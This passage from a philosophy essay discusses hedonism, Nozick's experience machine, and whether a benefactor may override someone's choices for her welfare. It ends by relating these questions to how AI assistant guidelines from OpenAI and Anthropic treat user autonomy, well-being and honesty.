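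A hedonist will say that the harder life just makes a better story. King tries to block this reply by stipulating that Frances would have valued the hardship as part of her life if she had thought about it. But people can value parts of their lives that did them no good. The father in Overvold's example, who died so that his sons could go to college, would presumably have valued his sacrifice too. King's case is therefore weaker evidence against hedonism than the case of the deceived businessman, since nobody would say that the deception made his life finer.

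Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time*, instead distinguishes how someone is doing at a particular moment from how well a longer period or a whole life goes. This distinction doesn't settle the businessman's case, because he was deceived every day as well as over his whole life, and we can still ask how well he was doing on any one of those days. Kneer and Haybron's participants gave a cheerful man lower ratings for "doing well" after learning that his family and friends despised him. Many people therefore don't use "doing well" as if it depended only on a person's mind and body.

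### Well-being in our own decisions

Scanlon thinks we have a rough idea of well-being but seldom need it when we think about our own lives. Someone deciding whether to learn French thinks about the conversations she could have and how much she would enjoy them. She gains nothing by adding to these reasons that learning French would increase her well-being. She also doesn't need a theory of exactly which reasons concern her own good.

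If Scanlon is right, a woman who is offered the machine will think about her friends, her unfinished book and the bliss she would give up by refusing, without first sorting them into what is good for her and what matters for other reasons. When researchers ask her what would be best "for herself", they are asking her to do this sorting, perhaps for the first time. This supports Hewitt's doubt about people who choose for themselves.

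It doesn't support the same doubt about people who judge someone else's life. Scanlon thinks the idea of well-being matters more from the point of view of a friend or a parent, and he uses it to draw fine distinctions himself. He imagines a man who gives up an ambition to help his family. The man's new life has more joy and less stress, and it may be the one he should choose, but Scanlon thinks it could still be worse for him because of the accomplishments he misses. A hedonist would disagree, but could hardly deny that the judgement is about the man's own good.

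Individuals do sometimes need to think about their own well-being. The mother who turned down a job abroad for her son's sake was thinking about hers when she recognised how much she was giving up. A rough idea of well-being was enough for her, since a job she would have loved would have been good for her on any plausible theory. But the argument between hedonists and their critics depends on where well-being ends and other values begin, and ordinary decisions give us little practice in drawing that boundary.

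### Does the reply prove too much?

Hedonists now have a reply to every case in this debate. If someone says that the businessman, the twin in the tank, or the wife whose considerate husband had stopped loving her was worse off, a hedonist can say that the judgement is really about morality, beauty, excellence, meaning or how the life went. If this reply is always available, no judgement about a case could count against hedonism.

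Defenders of any other theory could reply in the same way. A philosopher might believe that only knowledge is good for people. If we object that a woman who learns a great deal while in constant agony is badly off, he could answer that we are really making the moral judgement that someone should help her, or that we find suffering ugly, or that her life is going badly although she herself is well off. Nobody would accept this answer, because we are sure that agony is bad *for her*.

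We can be sure of this only if we can trust some of our intuitions about well-being. Bramble asked Silverstein and Crisp which intuitions we can still trust, and he asks the same of those who appeal to other values. Silverstein suggests that the desire for happiness is a special case, but Bramble finds his argument for this underdeveloped.

Our judgement that pain is bad for the person who feels it passes a fairly strict test, because we still make it after setting other values aside. Suppose a woman living alone on an island has a toothache. Nobody has failed to help her, because nobody knows she is there. The pain makes her no less virtuous, and she works just as well as before. It still seems obvious that the toothache is bad for her, so hedonists are entitled to rely on this judgement.

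But their critics accept it too. Hedonists differ in claiming that *only* pleasure and pain are good or bad for people in themselves. Judgements about toothache don't support that restriction, so hedonists need other intuitions, such as the intuition that two lives that feel the same must be equally good for the people who live them. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble says that the right motivation for hedonism is the experience requirement, the principle that nothing can benefit or harm you unless it affects your experience.

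A critic can attribute these intuitions to something else just as easily. When we feel that the deceived businessman was fine, we may be judging that he was happy, which everyone agrees he was. The experience requirement may seem obvious because almost every serious harm we have come across eventually affected someone's experience, so we have little practice in thinking about harms that never do. Neither explanation proves the requirement false. But a hedonist who dismisses the intuition about the twins because other values *might* have produced it must check the experience requirement in the same way before relying on it.

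A hedonist could answer that general principles are more trustworthy than reactions to stories. Heathwood notes that we have intuitions about general claims as well as about particular cases, and a bare principle lacks details that might disgust us, like the tank, or anger us, like the unfaithful wife. This is a fair point, but Bramble says it seems only a "relatively small step" from the thought behind the principle to hedonism. Anyone who uses the principle to discredit judgements about cases is therefore assuming most of what is in dispute.

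Kagan's distinction is more independent of hedonism, because he allows that bodily changes may be good or bad for a person. If we had good reason to accept that benefits must change a person's mind or body, his distinction would give us good reason to reassign the judgement about the businessman. But the strongest reason to accept this seems to be the feeling that other events don't affect the person, and the critic can question that feeling too.

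### When the other values point the other way

Explanations that appeal to other values can be tested, because they imply that people's verdicts should change when a life has more or less of those values. If people think the wife with the considerate husband is worse off because they admire her life less, they should stop thinking so when her life is made more admirable than the one they are comparing it with.

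Suppose two women are equally happy. One has a husband who loves her, and she leads a decent, ordinary life. The other's husband stopped loving her years ago and has kindly hidden it from her. This deceived woman inherited a fortune that she would never have spent, and she gives it to a hospital, where it saves hundreds of children. Her life is morally better than the first woman's and, on most accounts, more meaningful. If people still say that the woman whose husband loves her is better off, even when they can answer that the two are equally well off, hedonists can't explain this as admiration for her life.

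The opposite result would be harder to interpret. If people said that the deceived woman was better off, they might be mixing moral value into their judgements about well-being, as hedonists suspect. Or they might think that saving the children was good for her, and a critic who counts meaning towards well-being could agree.

A hedonist could also respond to the first result by following Kagan and saying that the loved woman's *life* went better although she herself was no better off. To check this, we could ask people how well off each woman is on a single evening, when both are sitting contentedly beside their husbands. Someone who thinks the deceived woman is worse off even then isn't just judging how her life went as a whole. The hedonist would then need to show that people are wrong about her well-being, not just that they are talking about something else.

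## What follows for someone whose task is to promote another person's welfare?

Suppose the woman who refuses the machine agrees that it would be better for her. It would raise her well-being from 60 points to 100, but she refuses because her real life has 50 points of other value. Suppose also that she has a benefactor who accepts hedonism and whose only aim is to make her as well off as possible. The benefactor has a key to her flat and could sedate her and connect her to a machine. She wouldn't remember having refused, so she would never feel wronged.

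If hedonism is true, plugging her into the machine gains her 40 points and serves his aim. He would have a reason to leave her alone if her refusal showed that the machine was bad for her, but hedonists who explain the refusal by her other values take that reason away.

Most people will think that the benefactor must not plug the woman in. This doesn't count against hedonism, because hedonism is a theory of what is good for her, not of what anyone may do to her. It implies that he should plug her in only if we add a further premise, such as that we should always do what is best for a person. A hedonistic utilitarian comes closest to accepting such a premise. The utilitarian might still object for the sake of the woman's family, or because people would live in fear if benefactors plugged others in. But if the woman has no family and the benefactor can keep a secret, the utilitarian has to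 approve. That is a problem for utilitarianism, which a hedonist about well-being can reject.

Other theories of well-being can also give a benefactor reason to act in equally alarming ways. Suppose that contact with reality is good for people whether or not they want it, and that a man with no close ties has happily plugged into the machine. A benefactor who cared only about the man's welfare would drag him out if reality would do him more good than the bliss. A benefactor who thought achievement was good for people might lock a lazy violinist in a room with her violin. If people can choose against their own good, as many theories allow, a benefactor who aims only at their welfare will sometimes have a reason to override their choices.

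### Her consent

A refusal can be evidence about what is good for someone, but it is also a decision. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion she needs because she believes that God forbids it. Her doctor may be certain that the transfusion would save her life and give her many more years to enjoy, but must not give it to her if she is an adult who understands what she is refusing. Her refusal counts because it is her decision about her own body, and nobody treats it as evidence about whether the blood would help.

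So the benefactor can be obliged to respect the woman's refusal even if it is almost no evidence of what is good for her. He might try to account for this by giving her consent a weight. Suppose he decides that overriding her is as bad as losing 50 points. He will leave her alone if the machine would raise her welfare by only 40. But if someone builds a machine that would raise it to 120, a gain of 60, he will plug her in.

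Anyone who thinks that no machine could be good enough to justify connecting a person without her consent has to treat that consent as a limit on what a benefactor may do for her, not as one more thing to weigh. Nozick called such limits "side constraints" and discussed them in the same chapter as the experience machine. But a benefactor whose *only* aim is her welfare can't recognise such a limit unless having her decisions respected is itself part of her welfare, which hedonists deny.

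A more modest reason for leaving her alone is that he might be wrong about hedonism, but this gives her only limited protection. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that the machine would make her 40 points better off and a 20% chance that it would make her 40 points worse off. The expected gain for her is still (0.8 × 40) − (0.2 × 40) = 24 points. With these stakes, his doubts would stop him only if he thought he was more likely to be wrong than right. Perhaps they should worry him more than this calculation implies, because she would seem equally blissful in the tank even if he had made a mistake, and he would never find out.

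### Respecting a choice without agreeing with it

The benefactor can respect her choice and still try to change her mind. He can explain why he thinks only experiences count, or suggest that she has failed to imagine how happy she would be. But he would not be respecting her choice if he invented a famine to frighten her into the tank, or got her to sign the form when she was drunk.

The case is harder if he can correctly predict that she would agree after a year's thought. He could plug her in tonight and save her a year of ordinary life, but he would be acting on his own forecast before she had decided anything. He still has to ask her, just as a man has to ask his girlfriend to marry him even if he is sure she would agree.

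The situation changes if she can no longer choose. Suppose an accident has left her in a permanent coma, but a machine could still give her experiences. If she never expressed a view about such machines, the benefactor overrides no wish of hers by plugging her in, and he can naturally ask only what would be best for her. If she had said she would never want it, many people would hesitate to plug her in, even though she has no waking life left to lose. Their hesitation is hard to explain as concern for her experiences. Even if a person's good is what we should want for her out of care, as Darwall holds, we seem to owe her something besides care.

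What she values may also give the benefactor a reason not to plug her in. If she stayed out to bring up a child she had promised to look after, he would wrong the child by plugging her in. If she stayed out for astronomy, perhaps nobody else has a claim on her time, but by her own reckoning he would still destroy 50 points of one kind of value to gain 40 of another. A hedonist who explains her refusal by those 50 points has to admit that the benefactor may make things worse overall.

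### The man who wants to build a monument

It is less clear that he should *help* her with the things she values. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) describes a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denies that this preference gives the man as strong a claim to other people's help with the monument as he would have to their help in getting enough to eat.

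Suppose his village can spare just enough money to buy either stone for him or bread for a hungry neighbour. If the villagers went by the strength of preferences, and he wanted the stone more than she wanted the bread, they would have to buy the stone. Scanlon calls a standard for comparing effects on different people "subjective" if it relies solely on their own preferences, and "objective" otherwise. He argues that subjective standards conflict strongly with our intuitions about urgency, so we seem to be using an objective one. But he finds the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular. For example, we may call hunger urgent partly because we already think that other people should relieve it.

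Whatever justifies the standard, helping the man is a different job from helping his project. A nurse responsible for his health brings him soup, while a mason he has hired can do excellent work cutting stone even if the man's health gets worse. If the nurse spent her budget on stone because he wanted it more than soup, she would be doing the mason's job.

The example leaves open whether the monument benefits him. He might enjoy building it enough for a hedonist to think it worth the hunger, and a desire theorist who sets no limits on which desires count could say that it benefits him more than the food. If the nurse were responsible for his welfare as a whole, she might then have to buy stone. The villagers could still feed his neighbour first, because Scanlon's claim is about what they owe him, and they may owe him less help with something that benefits him more.

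The man has a stronger claim to be left alone than to be helped. The villagers don't have to buy his stone, but they shouldn't take away his chisel or force-feed him. Similarly, the woman can forbid the benefactor to plug her in, whatever her reasons, but he doesn't have to buy her a telescope just because she stayed out of the machine for the sake of astronomy.

He might still buy her a telescope. Once he accepts that the machine is out of the question, he can look for the best life for her among those she would agree to. If a telescope would raise her welfare from 60 points to 70, buying it serves his aim. But suppose the same money would buy a holiday that raised her welfare to 75. If she would happily take either but cares more about the telescope, he has to decide whether his task is to promote her welfare or to help with her astronomy.

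### Instructions for AI assistants

Companies that train AI assistants have to make a similar decision. OpenAI records its decision in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company's description of the foundation of its approach: "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". "Matters" here most naturally means what people care about, the first of the two senses that Silverstein found in Nozick, so an assistant that followed this instruction would help with the monument.

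The Spec also deals with predictions like the benefactor's. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can say they might regret it. But it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

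*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about well-being. It asks Anthropic's model, Claude, to give appropriate weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user" as well as immediate interests, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone plans to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs, even if it harms their interests. This instruction assumes, as the hedonist's reply to Nozick does, that people can choose against their own good.

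Under either company's instructions, an assistant could mention to the monument builder that he is going hungry and then help him with his plans. Neither step requires a theory of well-being. Hedonists and their critics can both help people with what they care about, let them make their own decisions and tell them the truth. Askell and colleagues defend honesty largely on the ground that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them. Claude therefore shouldn't tell a user a pleasant lie that he would never discover, even if hedonism is true and the lie would be good for him.

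Anthropic's rule about relying on Claude depends partly on the person's own judgement, since reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. But Anthropic also tells Claude to take care where it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in someone's interest, which requires some idea of what a person's interest is. Anthropic's use of "flourishing" and OpenAI's instruction to minimise harm require one too. A rough idea is usually enough, since every plausible theory counts hunger and misery as bad for people, at least because of their effects.

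The theories disagree about a lonely man who talks to an assistant every evening and is as content as he would be with friends. If he wants only the conversation, helping him pursue what matters to him may not involve mentioning friends. Askell and colleagues want Claude to support someone like him while showing that it cares about him having other sources of support. A hedonist can agree if friends would probably make him happier in the long run. If they wouldn't, she has to say that he is missing nothing, while many of her critics would say that he, like Polly in the tank, is missing friendship.

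Claude is supposed to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a positive presence in someone's life, so that it doesn't impose its own notion of what is good for people. Askell and colleagues include "encouraging genuine connection" in that wisdom. But a hedonist could say that it also contains the judgements about false friends that she is trying to explain away.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses what well-being is for the people such systems serve. It cites Nozick's 1974 book for the objection that pleasure is presumably not the only thing good in itself, since meaningful accomplishment seems to be too. Hedonists have the same reply to this as to people's refusal to enter the machine, but the dispute often makes no difference to an assistant that acts on request. A user who wants to write a novel herself wants help with her chapters rather than a finished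 book, whether or not writing it is good for her. If she hasn't said which she wants, the assistant can ask her instead of relying on a view about the value of accomplishment.
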